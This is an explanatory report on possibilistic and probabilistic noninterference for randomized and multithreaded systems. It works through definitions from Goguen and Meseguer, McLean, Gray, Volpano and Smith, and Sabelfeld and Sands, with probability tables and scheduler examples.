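# Possibilistic and probabilistic noninterference for randomized systems

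## What does noninterference require when a system makes random choices?

Noninterference is a security requirement for systems that handle confidential and public data together. A system meets it when changing the secret input, the data that needs protection, changes nothing that an outsider can see. The outsider, or observer, knows how the system works, sees its public output and tries to infer the secret from it. (Older papers write "high" for secret and "low" for public.)

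Computer scientists first defined noninterference for systems that always give the same output for the same input. But encryption programs pick random keys, operating systems interleave programs in an unpredictable order, and language models draw their words from a probability distribution. For such systems, "changes nothing that an outsider can see" has two main readings. The possibilistic reading concerns which outputs can occur, and the probabilistic reading concerns how often each occurs.

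### The definition for deterministic systems

The standard definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. A history w is the list of all commands so far, each paired with the user who issued it. To find out whether the secret users affect a public user u, delete every command of theirs from w. Call the shorter history purge(w). The system satisfies noninterference if, for every history w and every public user u,

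out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)).

Suppose a secret user creates a file F and a public user then asks whether F exists. Purging the secret user's actions leaves only the question, and if F did not exist at the start, the answer is "no". Noninterference therefore requires the same answer for the full history, whatever the secret user has done with F. Real systems break this rule easily. In *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, Ryan describes a public user who tries to create a file and learns from the error message that a secret file already has that name.

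Deleting the secret commands may look like a narrower test than changing them, but the two come to the same thing. If w and w′ differ only in their secret commands, they have the same purged history, and therefore

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)) = out(u, purge(w′)) = out(u, w′).

Ryan compares this to the ordinary mathematical way of stating that a function does not depend on one of its variables.

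### Where the equation breaks down

The definition requires "out" to be a function, with one value for each history. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* lists determinism among the assumptions the definition depends on. A machine might ignore its secret users, toss a coin and show the result to the public user. It may show heads when run on w and tails when run on purge(w), so the equation seems to fail, although the machine leaks nothing. Two runs on the same history could differ in the same way, because out(u, w) no longer has a single value.

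For a system that runs over time, "the output" in the equation has to mean the whole sequence of things the observer sees. Looking only at the latest output does not repair the equation, because that output can depend on how an earlier choice came out as well as on the inputs. In an example of McLean's, a system answers the input a with either x or y, and it can answer a later input b with c only if the earlier answer was x.

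Ryan calls the restriction to deterministic systems a serious limitation, since most systems of interest are not deterministic. Sometimes designers add randomness for cryptography, and sometimes the model leaves out internal details that would have determined the outcome. Ryan also points out that nobody can judge noninterference by looking at one run at a time. If a secret action followed by a public one is a possible run, then the public action alone must also be a possible run, and checking that means looking at other runs. We therefore have to compare everything the system may do under one secret with everything it may do under another. We can represent these possible behaviors as a set or a probability distribution, depending on where the alternatives come from.

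### Three kinds of "either a or b"

A designer may have left a choice open. For example, the specification of a search function might allow matching records to be returned in any order. The programmer picks an order, and the finished program may always use it. The specification gives no probabilities for the possible orders, and such probabilities may not exist.

In other cases, something in the program's environment makes the choice while the program runs. It may be a user pressing one of two buttons, or a scheduler deciding which waiting thread or process takes the next step. The program's text gives no probabilities here either. The environment may follow regular patterns, but one would have to study it to learn them.

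A coin toss differs from both, because the program itself draws the outcome and the probabilities are part of its description.

The three are easy to confuse on paper. Ryan works in CSP, a notation for processes that interact by taking part in shared events. CSP has separate symbols for a choice that the environment makes and a choice that the process makes internally. Ryan considers two processes that perform a and then either b or c. The environment chooses between b and c in the first process, and the process itself chooses in the second. Both have the same set of possible runs, but a user who will accept only b will always get it from the first process and may wait forever on the second, which may already have chosen c.

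In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong reserve "probabilistic choice" for explicit randomization and use "nondeterministic choice" for behaviour that the program leaves underspecified, for instance because a scheduler will decide it. In their lecture slides *Probabilistic Automata* (2008), Katoen and Noll list four uses of nondeterminism: freedom for the implementer, freedom for the scheduler, an environment whose behaviour the model does not stipulate, and incomplete information. Throughout this report, nondeterminism means a choice that a model of the system leaves open, with no probabilities attached.

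Treating an open choice between two options as a fair coin flip adds an assumption that nothing in the model supports. An implementer may later settle the choice in a way that depends on the secret, and a scheduler may favour some threads over others.

Many systems combine open choices with coin tosses. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill put the open choice first and the coin tosses after it. Each way of making the open choice then has its own probability distribution over runs, and no single distribution covers all the runs of the system. O'Neill and colleagues similarly treat all nondeterministic choices as though someone had specified them before the program started.

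The secret input can be treated as another open choice in this scheme, so the modeller does not have to guess how likely each secret is. Often nobody knows these likelihoods. Halpern and O'Neill remark that if the secret is a string that someone types, a teenager and an adult will not type the same strings with the same frequency. The modeller only needs to know how the system behaves once it has a given secret.

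### The two definitions

Hold the public input fixed, and suppose that every choice apart from the secret is a coin toss. Write P(o | s) for the probability that the observer sees the public output o when the secret is s. For simplicity, let the possible outputs form a finite or countable list. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero:

support(P(output | s)) = { o : P(o | s) > 0 }.

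The two versions of noninterference are then as follows.

- Possibilistic: support(P(output | s)) = support(P(output | s′)) for all secrets s and s′.
- Probabilistic: P(o | s) = P(o | s′) for all secrets s and s′ and every output o.

Volpano and Smith's *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language* defines both versions of noninterference in terms of a program's variables. Possibilistic noninterference requires the set of possible final values of the public variables to be independent of the initial values of the secret ones, and probabilistic noninterference requires the same of the joint distribution of those final values.

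A small table shows both conditions at work. Each row is a secret, each column an output, and each cell holds P(o | s).

| Secret | Output x | Output y | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If 1 and 2 were the only secrets, the system would satisfy both definitions, because the two rows are identical. If 1 and 3 were the only secrets, it would satisfy only the possibilistic definition, because x and y can both occur under either secret, but their probabilities depend on the secret. If 1 and 4 were the only secrets, it would satisfy neither, because an observer who sees z would know that the secret is 4.

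Where open choices remain, we can't fill in the table's cells. The possibilistic definition still applies, because we can list which outputs are possible under each secret. Each way of settling the open choices gives a table like the one above, and using the probabilistic definition means comparing the rows within every such table.

The probabilistic definition also has a reading in terms of what the observer believes. McLean writes the independence of public from secret information as p(L | H) = p(L), where L is what the public side sees and H is the secret. Suppose the observer starts with some probability P(s) for each secret. By Bayes' rule, after seeing o the observer's probability for s is

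P(s | o) = P(s) · P(o | s) / P(o).

If P(o | s) is the same for every s, it equals P(o), so the fraction cancels and the observer's beliefs do not change. This holds for any starting beliefs, so the definition does not need to mention them. Halpern and O'Neill express the idea as obtaining no evidence about the initial choice, but they compare only initial choices compatible with what the agent has seen. The definition above compares all secrets, so an output that only one secret can produce counts as a violation.

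O'Neill and colleagues conclude that in an interactive system, the secret s has to be the user's strategy, the rule by which they pick each input from what has happened so far. They discuss a program, due to Wittbold and Johnson, that picks a bit x, shows x to the secret user, reads a bit y from that user and publishes x xor y (which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ). Suppose x is a fair coin toss. If s is just y, the program passes both tests, because for any fixed y the published bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half each. But the secret user sees x before choosing y, so they can send a confidential bit z by entering z xor x. The program then publishes x xor z xor x, which is z. With strategies as the rows of the table, the program fails both definitions, since "send 0" and "send 1" lead to different outputs with certainty.

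### How the definitions imply each other

Once all the choices are probabilistic, the probabilistic definition implies the possibilistic one. The proof takes two lines:

Suppose P(o | s) = P(o | s′) for every output o. Then P(o | s) > 0 exactly when P(o | s′) > 0, so the two distributions have the same support.

Halpern and O'Neill prove a corresponding result for their own framework, but they also require every point of the system (a run at a given time) to have positive probability. They need this condition because they define "possible" by the set of runs, which can include runs with probability zero. In an example from Volpano and Smith, a program loops until a second thread changes a variable, and a fair coin flip determines which thread moves at each step. The program halts with probability 1, but there is a run in which every flip selects the looping thread. Defining possibility by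 the support excludes such runs.

The converse is false, and two secrets and two outputs are enough to show it.

| Secret | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both rows have the support {*a*, *b*}, so the system satisfies possibilistic noninterference. But an observer who thought the two secrets equally likely and then sees *a* should give secret 0 a probability of 0.9.

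Halpern and O'Neill give a more extreme example. Bob types one of n words, and the system passes it on to Alice's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes and Alice instead sees a word drawn at random from all n. Any word can appear whatever Bob typed, so Alice can never rule out any word. But if Bob chose his word uniformly and Alice sees x, the probability that he typed x is 1 − ε(n − 1)/n. With a thousand words and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.99, up from 0.001 before she saw the screen. McLean had already warned against ignoring probabilities in definitions of this kind.

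In a deterministic system, the two definitions are equivalent. Each row of the table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its support is the one output that the secret produces. Two rows with the same support are therefore the same distribution. Both definitions require the output to be the same for every secret, which is the condition Goguen and Meseguer set. Their machines were deterministic, so they had no reason to choose between the two definitions.

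### Measuring the difference between two rows

Probabilistic noninterference is strict: a difference in the tenth decimal place violates it. To describe how far a system falls short, one needs a distance between distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Here an event A is any set of outputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|, summing over all outputs o.

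The event containing every output more probable under P than under Q gives the maximum. In the two-by-two table, that event is {a}, and the distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when their supports have no output in common. Probabilistic noninterference therefore means that the total variation distance between every pair of rows is 0.

Aldini, Bravetti and colleagues, in *Two Formal Approaches for Approximating Noninterference Properties*, describe a cash-machine program that shows why a graded measure is useful. With probability p the program copies a customer's secret PIN into a public variable, and otherwise it writes a random number from 0 to 9999. If p is below 1, any of the 10,000 numbers can appear whatever the PIN is, so the program satisfies the possibilistic definition. If the random number is uniform, the rows for two different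 PINs differ in only two columns, by p in each, and the distance between them is exactly p. When p is very close to 0, Aldini and colleagues are willing to accept the program as an approximation of a secure one. The cosmic-ray system is the same program with p = 1 − ε, so it also satisfies the possibilistic definition, even though its rows lie 0.99 apart when ε = 0.01.

The possibilistic test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a system that leaks almost nothing. A service might always reply "ok" under one secret, and under another reply "error" with probability one in a billion and "ok" otherwise. The supports differ, so the service fails the test, although the distance between its two output distributions is only 0.000000001. Possibilistic noninterference is logically weaker than probabilistic noninterference, but it does not approximate it, because equal supports put no useful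 limit on how far apart two distributions are.

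## How can a system leak when every output remains possible?

Researchers developed possibilistic tests in the second half of the 1980s, when they first extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems. A program that prints a PIN half the time satisfies two well-known tests of this kind, nondeducibility and generalized noninterference.

### Nondeducibility

David Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in 1986. He treated each complete execution of a system as a possible world. The observer sees the public part of the actual world and works out which worlds would have looked the same. If some sequence of secret inputs occurs in none of those worlds, the observer can rule that sequence out, so information has flowed.

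McLean restates the idea with probabilities. Let H be a sequence of secret inputs and L a sequence of public inputs and outputs. The system is secure if, for every H and L,

if p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0, then p(H | L) > 0.

Possibilistic noninterference depends only on whether an observer can rule out any secret. An observer's probability for one secret may rise from 0.0001 to 0.99, but by this test they have deduced nothing as long as every other secret still has a probability above zero.

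This is the equal-support condition in another form. Since p(H | L) · p(L) = p(L | H) · p(H), and p(H) and p(L) are both positive, p(H | L) is positive exactly when p(L | H) is. So every public sequence that can occur must be possible under every secret.

The same equation makes the condition symmetric, so if information flows from secret to public, it also flows from public to secret. McLean objects that security should forbid only flow from secret to public, and he gives a counterexample. A public user types a number, the system shows it to a secret user, and the secret user must then type a different one. A public user who typed 7 knows that the secret user did not type 7, so p(H | L) = 0 when both inputs are 7, and the system fails the condition. McLean considers the system secure because the public user's choice restricted the secret user's and not the reverse.

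Nondeducibility also accepts systems that it should reject. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* describe a cipher in which one secret user supplies message bits, another supplies random key bits, and the system publishes their xor. Any published stream is compatible with any message, so the system passes. It still passes if each key bit is 0 with probability 0.99, even though each published bit then equals the message bit 99% of the time.

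### Generalized noninterference

Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference, from 1987, stays closer to Goguen and Meseguer's definition. A trace is a record of a system's inputs and outputs in order. A system satisfies generalized noninterference if, however secret inputs are inserted into or deleted from a trace it can produce, it can also produce a trace with the altered secret inputs and the same public events. The secret outputs may differ. Goguen and Meseguer require the public output to stay the same when the secret commands change, whereas McCullough requires only that the same public output could still occur.

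This condition requires that for any two traces, there is a third that combines the public events of the first with the secret inputs of the second. Halpern and O'Neill show that for systems that run in lockstep with a clock, the condition is a special case of nondeducibility.

McCullough himself abandoned the definition for a different reason. Connecting two systems that each satisfy it can produce a system that does not. He replaced it with restrictiveness, a stronger condition that still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. McLean says his own criticisms apply to both conditions.

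McLean's counterexample, given in a footnote, is a system that prints either the previous secret input or a randomly generated string when a public user gives a command. It passes the possibilistic test because the random generator could have produced any string x that appears on the public terminal, so the system could still print x if the secret inputs were different. McLean nonetheless says the system "is clearly not secure".

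### The PIN printer

McLean gives no odds for the choice between the secret and the random string. To see how bad the leak can be, suppose that the secret is a four-digit PIN and that the system tosses a fair coin on each call. On heads it prints the PIN, and on tails it prints a number drawn uniformly from the 10,000 possible PINs. The random draw will sometimes hit the true PIN, so

P(true PIN) = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/10,000 = 0.50005,

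P(any particular other number) = 1/2 · 1/10,000 = 0.00005.

All 10,000 outputs are possible whatever the PIN is. (This is the cash-machine program of Aldini and colleagues with p = 1/2, so the distributions for two different PINs lie exactly 1/2 apart.)

Suppose the observer starts by thinking all PINs equally likely and then sees 7315. Averaged over all PINs, the system prints each number with probability 0.0001. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the PIN is 7315 is now 0.0001 · 0.50005 / 0.0001, or 0.50005.

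Suppose a second call also prints 7315. The probability of two such outputs is 0.50005², or about 0.25005, if the PIN is 7315, and 0.00005² if it is any other number. The latter adds up to about 0.000025 over the 9,999 other PINs, so the probability that the PIN is 7315 is now 0.25005 / (0.25005 + 0.000025), or about 0.9999.

| What the observer has seen | How often this happens | Chance that the best guess is right |
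|---|---|---|
| One output | Always | 0.50005 |
| Two identical outputs | 0.2501 | 0.9999 |
| Two different outputs | 0.7499 | 0.3334 |

Averaged over the last two rows, the chance of a correct guess is still 0.50005, so the second call doesn't improve the guess on average. But the observer now knows whether the guess is nearly certain to be right or has a one-in-three chance. A third call raises the average chance to about 0.625, and over ten calls the true PIN appears at least twice with probability 0.99. Much smaller differences between distributions would take many more calls to exploit. Even after a thousand identical outputs, though, all 10,000 PINs would remain possible, and the system would still satisfy both definitions.

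### Probabilistic interference

Restrictiveness has the same flaw. In a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Gray (1991) describes a machine that remembers the latest secret input, 0 or 1. Each public output equals the remembered bit 95% of the time and the other bit 5% of the time. Gray proves that the machine is restrictive. Either output can follow from either state, and McCullough's formalism cannot represent how likely each one is.

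Gray is concerned with Trojan horses, programs that appear useful but secretly do something else. A Trojan horse with access to secret files could set the remembered bit, wait for three outputs and then set the next bit. An accomplice on the public side who takes the majority of each three outputs will misread a bit only about 0.7% of the time.

Gray named the problem probabilistic interference. His remedy, P-restrictiveness, assigns a probability to every transition of the machine and imposes two conditions. First, a secret input must not change how the machine's state looks to the observer. Second, if two states look the same to the observer, any visible event must be equally probable from both, and equally likely to lead to states of any given appearance. The 95% machine violates the second condition because its two states look alike but output 0 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Gray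 concedes that P-restrictiveness also rejects some systems that have no interference, since it compares single events, whereas restrictiveness allowed sequences.

### McLean's flow model

McLean's own proposal applies to any system whose state changes in steps. Let L_t be the values of all public objects at time t. Let H_s and L_s be the complete histories of the secret and public objects before t. The flow model requires

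p(L_t | H_s and L_s) = p(L_t | L_s).

In other words, someone who knows the whole public history could not predict the next public state any better by also learning the secret history. The PIN printer fails this condition because, if the PIN is 7315 and nobody has called the system yet, the left side for the output 7315 is 0.50005 and the right side is 0.0001. McLean notes that an encryption program can pass if the modeller treats encryption as adding random noise. The same program fails Goguen and Meseguer's definition.

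Using time also gives the model a direction of influence, which nondeducibility lacks. The equation restricts only the effect of the secret past on the public present, so public data may influence later secret data, as when a secret log records what public users do. If the objects include whatever time and resources a user can measure, the model also excludes leaks through timing.

McLean first tried a simpler version that used only the previous step:

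p(L_t | H_{t−1} and L_{t−1}) = p(L_t | L_{t−1}).

McLean rejected it because a system with an audit file can violate the equation without leaking secrets. Suppose a system must copy each piece of data into a secret audit file before writing it to a public file, so that users can't crash the system before the record exists. A public user submits a bit at time t − 2, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The bit enters the audit file at t − 1 and the public file at t. Suppose also that by t − 1 the public objects no longer contain the submission. Then anyone who sees a 1 in the audit file knows that the public file will hold a 1 at t, while someone who sees only the public objects at t − 1 gives it a probability of one half. The equation fails even though the public user only gets their own data back. McLean concludes that a security breach requires the secret value to cause the public value, not just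 be statistically related to it.

Full histories handle this case because L_s includes the bit submitted at t − 2, which already determines what the public file will hold. The audit file therefore adds no information, and the two sides are equal. McLean says he has not shown that the model can handle more elaborate examples, and that its correctness depends on the assumption that the histories of all objects are enough to separate harmless correlations from harmful ones.

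A small change to the example shows that they are not always enough. If the system itself draws a ticket number at random from 1 to 1,000, enters it in the secret audit file and then shows it to a public user, the number is in the secret history but not in the public one. For that number, the left side of the equation is therefore 1 and the right side is 0.001. The flow model rejects the system, although no secret user has influenced anything. Conditioning on the public history removes a correlation if its common cause appears in that history, but here the common cause is a random draw that appears only in the secret history.

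### Covert senders and receivers

One can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the secret side behaved differently. Gray (1992) gave two definitions for probabilistic systems, one based on Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference and the other on McLean's flow model, and proved that the second is strictly stronger. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) restates both definitions for a trusted system surrounded by untrusted ones.

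The trusted system might be a database server that holds secret and unclassified records. It is connected to covert senders, which have access to secrets, and covert receivers, which are not allowed to see them. Physical or software controls prevent the senders from reaching the receivers except through the server. Gray and Syverson are worried about Trojan horses in ordinary software rather than disloyal people, who could more easily "pass notes in the park". Developers want to verify only the server, so the model assumes the worst about everything else. All the senders and receivers conspire, they have unlimited computing power, and the senders can see every channel.

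Each side follows a strategy, which may itself involve coin tosses. The receivers' strategy can depend only on public events. Once we fix a sender strategy σ and a receiver strategy ρ, every event has a probability. Probabilistic noninterference requires that, for all sender strategies σ and σ′, every receiver strategy ρ and every event E that the receivers can recognise within a finite time,

P(E | σ, ρ) = P(E | σ′, ρ).

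The secret in this definition is the senders' strategy. For each way the receivers might behave, the rows for all sender strategies must be identical. The ticket system satisfies the definition because nothing the senders do changes the probability of any ticket number.

Gray and Syverson prove an equivalent condition, that the receivers know how probable any output is before they get it. They argue that such a system can still be useful to individual users, because "the receivers" stands for the entire public environment, including everyone who ever entered unclassified data, so one user can still learn from the database what another typed in.

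The stricter definition, the applied flow model, requires the next public output to have the same probability given the full history of all channels as given the public history alone, whatever the two strategies are. The ticket system fails it because the audit file contains the ticket number one step before it becomes public. The stricter definition is still useful because any system that meets it also satisfies probabilistic noninterference, and it is easier to verify. A proof can work directly with the probabilities in the system's description, without first deriving what the receivers would believe from their partial view. However, Gray and Syverson had verified only toy systems and thought real ones too complex to meet either standard.

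The weaker definition can also miss a leak. Suppose that, instead of a ticket number, the system generates a cryptographic key for a secret user and then shows it to a public one. The probabilities have the same form as before, so the system satisfies probabilistic noninterference even though it reveals the key. McLean had raised this problem for the original definition, which protects secret inputs and so does not cover a generated key. His solution is to count programs as inputs too. The key generator is then a secret program, so whatever it produces needs protection, whereas an audit file that only copies public data does not. The modeller therefore has to decide which programs are secret, because the probabilities alone do not distinguish a ticket number from a key.

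### When nobody knows the probabilities

Possibilistic definitions are still used despite the PIN printer example because probabilistic ones require modellers to assign probabilities, which O'Neill and colleagues say they are often "unable or unwilling" to do.

The modeller doesn't need to know the probabilities of the secrets, but unknown probabilities within the system itself are a problem. McLean's program "nondeterministically" prints the secret or a random string. The same specification allows a program that prints the secret half the time, which is the PIN printer, and one that prints it once in a billion calls, in which case an observer would learn almost nothing from any realistic number of calls.

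A possibilistic test still works on such a specification. If the system fails, some output can occur under one secret but not under another, so an observer who sees that output can rule out a secret with certainty, however rare the output is. A pass is much weaker evidence, because systems that pass range from the PIN printer to ones that leak nothing. Possibilistic definitions can also be easier to use on large systems. McCullough proved that connecting two restrictive systems produces another restrictive system, while Gray obtained only a limited result of this kind for P-restrictiveness.

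Halpern and O'Neill suggest a compromise for modellers who can tell likely from unlikely but can't give exact probabilities. Each event gets one of three grades: impossible, possible but very unlikely, or possible and likely. Secrecy requires each event to have the same grade under every secret. The PIN printer fails this test because the true PIN is a likely output and every other number is very unlikely. But a system that outputs *a* with probability 0.9 under one secret and 0.1 under another would probably pass, since most people would grade both probabilities as likely.

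## How can the scheduling of threads reveal a secret?

Threads are sequences of commands that share one memory and take turns on the processor. Many programs leave the order of these turns to the scheduler. Every real scheduler follows some rule, and under that rule the time one thread spends on secret data can affect what another thread makes public. A possibilistic test can miss this leak, even though it seems suited to programs that leave the order open.

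Smith and Volpano (1999), in *Confinement Properties for Multi-Threaded Programs*, give the example of an applet that a user downloads to fill in a tax return. The applet needs the user's financial data, and it sends billing information back to the site it came from. The user wants to be sure the billing information contains nothing about the tax return. The user's computer can limit what the applet observes, for instance by denying it access to a clock, but the applet's threads can still measure time by racing each other.

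### A race between two threads

Suppose that x is a secret bit and y is a public variable that starts at 0. Volpano and Smith consider these two threads, where "skip" does nothing for one step:

- Thread A: (if x = 1 then (skip; skip)); y := 1
- Thread B: skip; y := 0

Thread A sets y to 1 whatever the secret x is, and x only affects whether A first runs two steps that do nothing. Run alone, A always leaves y at 1 and B always leaves it at 0. When they run together, whichever thread finishes last determines the final value of y.

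If the scheduler may pick either thread at any step, either thread can finish last, whichever value x has. The program therefore satisfies possibilistic noninterference. It also passed the same authors' earlier type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check without running the program.

Now suppose the scheduler tosses a fair coin at each step to choose which thread runs. If x = 0, A has two steps, the test and the assignment. B also has two, so by symmetry each thread finishes last with probability 1/2.

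If x = 1, A has four steps and B still has two. Then y ends as 0 only if A takes all four of its steps before B has taken both of its own. This can happen in two ways:

- The first four tosses all select A, with probability 1/16.
- The first five tosses select A four times and B once, and the fifth selects A. B's turn can be any of the first four, which gives four sequences with probability 1/32 each.

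The total is 1/16 + 4/32 = 3/16, so B finishes first, and y ends as 1, with probability 1 − 3/16 = 13/16.

| Secret x | y ends as 0 | y ends as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 13/16 |

The total variation distance between the rows is 5/16, and longer delays increase it. With ten skips in B and twenty in A's branch, y ends as 1 with probability about 0.003 if x = 0 and about 0.975 if x = 1, so the program almost always copies the secret into y.

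### Taking turns

A more predictable scheduler can make the leak complete. Under round-robin scheduling, the threads take turns of a fixed length. Suppose each turn lasts one step and A goes first in the original program.

If x = 0, A tests x, B skips, A sets y to 1 and B sets y to 0. If x = 1, A tests x, B skips, A skips, B sets y to 0, and A then skips once more and sets y to 1. The final value of y always equals x.

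This small version leaks nothing if B goes first, because A then finishes last for both values of x. Smith and Volpano replace the skips with a command c that takes longer than one turn. A runs c twice if x = 1, and B runs it once. In that version, y ends up equal to x whichever thread starts.

Every round-robin run is also possible under the scheduler that may pick any thread. The program passed the possibilistic test only because of runs that the round-robin scheduler never produces. Smith and Volpano conclude that noninterference is not a safety property, meaning that a system can lose it when some of its possible runs are removed.

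### Making a secret branch take one step

Volpano and Smith's remedy is a command called "protect". The scheduler cannot interrupt a protected command, which counts as a single step however much work it does. If A's "if" is protected, A takes two steps for either value of x. Under the coin-tossing scheduler, each row of the table then becomes 1/2 and 1/2.

Their type system combines this command with restrictions on where secrets may appear:

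- A program may not assign an expression containing a secret variable to a public variable.
- An "if" or a loop whose condition depends on a secret may not assign to public variables.
- The condition of a "while" loop must be public.
- An "if" with a secret condition must be protected and may not contain "while" loops.

The rule about "while" loops is needed because a protected loop that never ended would freeze every other thread, and an unprotected loop could let the secret control the order in which the threads run. In an example from Smith and Volpano, the first thread waits for the second if x = 1, and the second waits for the first if x = 0. The first thread sets y to 1 and the second sets it to 0, so y ends up equal to x under any scheduler that keeps giving both threads turns. This program fails even the possibilistic test.

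Volpano and Smith prove that every program that follows their rules satisfies probabilistic noninterference. They represent the state of a running program by the commands each thread has left to run and the current contents of memory. The program's execution is then a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

If two copies of a program have memories that differ only in secret variables, the rules ensure that whichever thread runs next, both copies have the same commands left and the same public values afterwards. The two distributions therefore agree on everything except the secret variables after one step and, by induction, after any number of steps. Volpano and Smith assume that the scheduler picks each thread with equal probability, but they note that any fixed distribution would also work.

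The result covers only what the program's own threads can observe. Paul Kocher had shown that an attacker can discover a private RSA key by timing the computations that use it. Inside a protected loop, such a computation would look like a single step to other threads, but someone outside the program could still time it.

The rules also exclude many harmless programs. A thread may not contain a "while" loop whose condition depends on secret data, even if the thread never touches a public variable. Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), in *Security for Multithreaded Programs under Cooperative Scheduling*, also call "protect" nonstandard and difficult to implement.

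Russo and Sabelfeld get the same effect with cooperative scheduling, in which a thread keeps the processor until it finishes or executes a "yield" command. Their method automatically inserts yields throughout the program, except inside branches and loops with secret conditions, so no other thread can run in the middle of a computation whose length depends on a secret. They tried it on the GNU Pth thread library, which they modified to use round-robin scheduling. As with "protect", a long secret computation makes every other thread wait.

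### Keeping track of running time

*A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* (Smith, 2001) drops the requirement that every secret branch be protected. Its type system records which variables a command may assign to and which variables its running time may depend on. Within a thread, a command whose running time depends on a secret cannot come before an assignment to a public variable.

Thread A breaks this rule. Threads that use only secret variables always satisfy it, even if they contain loops, and so do threads that use only public variables.

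A programmer can repair A by adding an "else" branch with two skips. The thread then takes four steps whatever x is, so y ends as 1 with probability 13/16 in both rows. Protecting the branch instead makes this probability 1/2 in both rows. Both repairs work, since probabilistic noninterference requires only that the rows be equal.

Smith's proof uses probabilistic bisimulation, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had studied under the name "lumpability" and to which Kim Larsen and Arne Skou later gave its present name. The idea is to sort the states of a Markov chain into classes whose members behave alike. Write P(s, C) for the probability of moving from state s into class C in one step. The sorting is a probabilistic bisimulation if, for any two states s and t in the same class and for every class C,

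P(s, C) = P(t, C).

It follows that s and t also give the same probability of being in class C after n steps. Write Pₙ(s, C) for that probability. If the claim holds for n steps, then Pₙ(D, C) has a single value for all states in a class D, and

Pₙ₊₁(s, C) = Σ P(s, D) · Pₙ(D, C), summing over all classes D.

Replacing s with t changes nothing on the right-hand side, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps.

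Applying this to secrets also requires all states in a class to have the same public values. If the starting states for x = 0 and x = 1 are in the same class, the public variables have the same distribution after every step. The unprotected program fails this condition. After two steps, y is 1 with probability 1/4 if x = 0, because the coin may select A twice, but it cannot be 1 yet if x = 1.

The method led Smith to an awkward assumption. Suppose two copies of a program differ only in that one has an extra thread that does nothing. The useful thread takes the next step with probability 1 when it is alone and 1/2 when the extra thread is present, so the two copies' states are not bisimilar. Smith saw no leak here, because the program's threads can't observe that one copy runs more slowly. But to make the proof work, Smith had to assume that finished threads keep taking turns and wasting processor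 time.

### A condition for every scheduler

All these results concern particular schedulers, but a programming language usually does not specify the scheduler. In *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, Sabelfeld and Sands therefore use probabilistic bisimulation to define a security condition that holds under any scheduler. The condition allows a program to create threads as it runs. It is also compositional, so a developer can check the parts of a program separately and then combine them.

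The condition has to be strict to be compositional. Thread A on its own always ends with y = 1, so a check of its final output would find no leak. It leaks only when a thread like B runs beside it. A condition that guarantees safety alongside any other thread must also compare when A assigns to y, which is at its second step if x = 0 and its fourth if x = 1.

In *Noninterfering Schedulers* (2013), Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow describe Sabelfeld and Sands's condition as complete lock-step execution, meaning that two runs that start with different secrets must correspond at every step. The paper also cites Sabelfeld's proof that no weaker condition can both be compositional and cover the same full class of schedulers.

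Requiring lock-step execution rules out some useful programs. Popescu and colleagues describe a server that repeatedly reads two public values and starts three threads. One thread adds the first value to a private database, and the other two add the two values to a public database. The private thread never affects anything public, but the program fails Sabelfeld and Sands's condition because that thread's running time may depend on the private database's contents.

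### Noninterfering schedulers

Popescu and colleagues accept programs like this server by putting a condition on the scheduler as well. They call a thread visible if it, or a thread descended from it, will change something public in the future. All other threads are invisible. A scheduler is noninterfering if, at every point in every possible run and for every visible thread v,

P(v is the next visible thread to run) = P(the scheduler would pick v now if the invisible threads had never existed).

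On the left, any number of invisible steps may come before v runs. On the right, the invisible threads are missing from both the waiting threads and the history that the scheduler uses.

The uniform scheduler, which picks every waiting thread with equal probability, meets this condition. Suppose that two visible and three invisible threads are waiting and that the invisible ones keep running. The probability that a given visible thread runs before the other is

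1/5 + (3/5)(1/5) + (3/5)²(1/5) + … = (1/5) / (1 − 3/5) = 1/2,

which is also its probability of being picked if only the two visible threads exist. Ordinary round-robin scheduling meets the condition too, since an invisible thread delays the visible ones without changing their order.

A small change to round-robin lets an invisible thread change the order of visible steps. Suppose that the first turn lasts one step, the second two steps, the third three steps, and so on. If an invisible thread runs between the visible threads v₁ and v₂, then v₂ gets the third turn and runs for three steps. Without the invisible thread, v₂ gets the second turn and runs for only two steps before v₁ runs again.

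The program must also meet a condition that does not involve probabilities. If it is run from two memories that differ only in secrets, then whenever a thread takes a step in one run, the corresponding thread's step in the other must have the same effect on the public variables and create the same number of new threads. The new threads must match in the same way. Two threads no longer have to match once neither can affect anything public again.

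Popescu and colleagues derive probabilistic noninterference from these two conditions. Under this property, the public variables go through the same sequence of values with the same probabilities, whatever the secrets are. How long each value lasts may still depend on a secret. The result extends the guarantee in Smith's later work from the uniform scheduler to all noninterfering ones, and covers programs that never end, such as the server. One proof about the scheduler is enough for every program that runs on it, and checking each program involves no probabilities.

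Popescu and colleagues call their condition on programs possibilistic noninterference, but it is much stronger than requiring equal sets of possible outputs. The two-thread race meets that requirement but fails their condition, because A's assignment comes at different steps. Their theorem therefore does not give a probabilistic guarantee for every program with a possibilistic proof.

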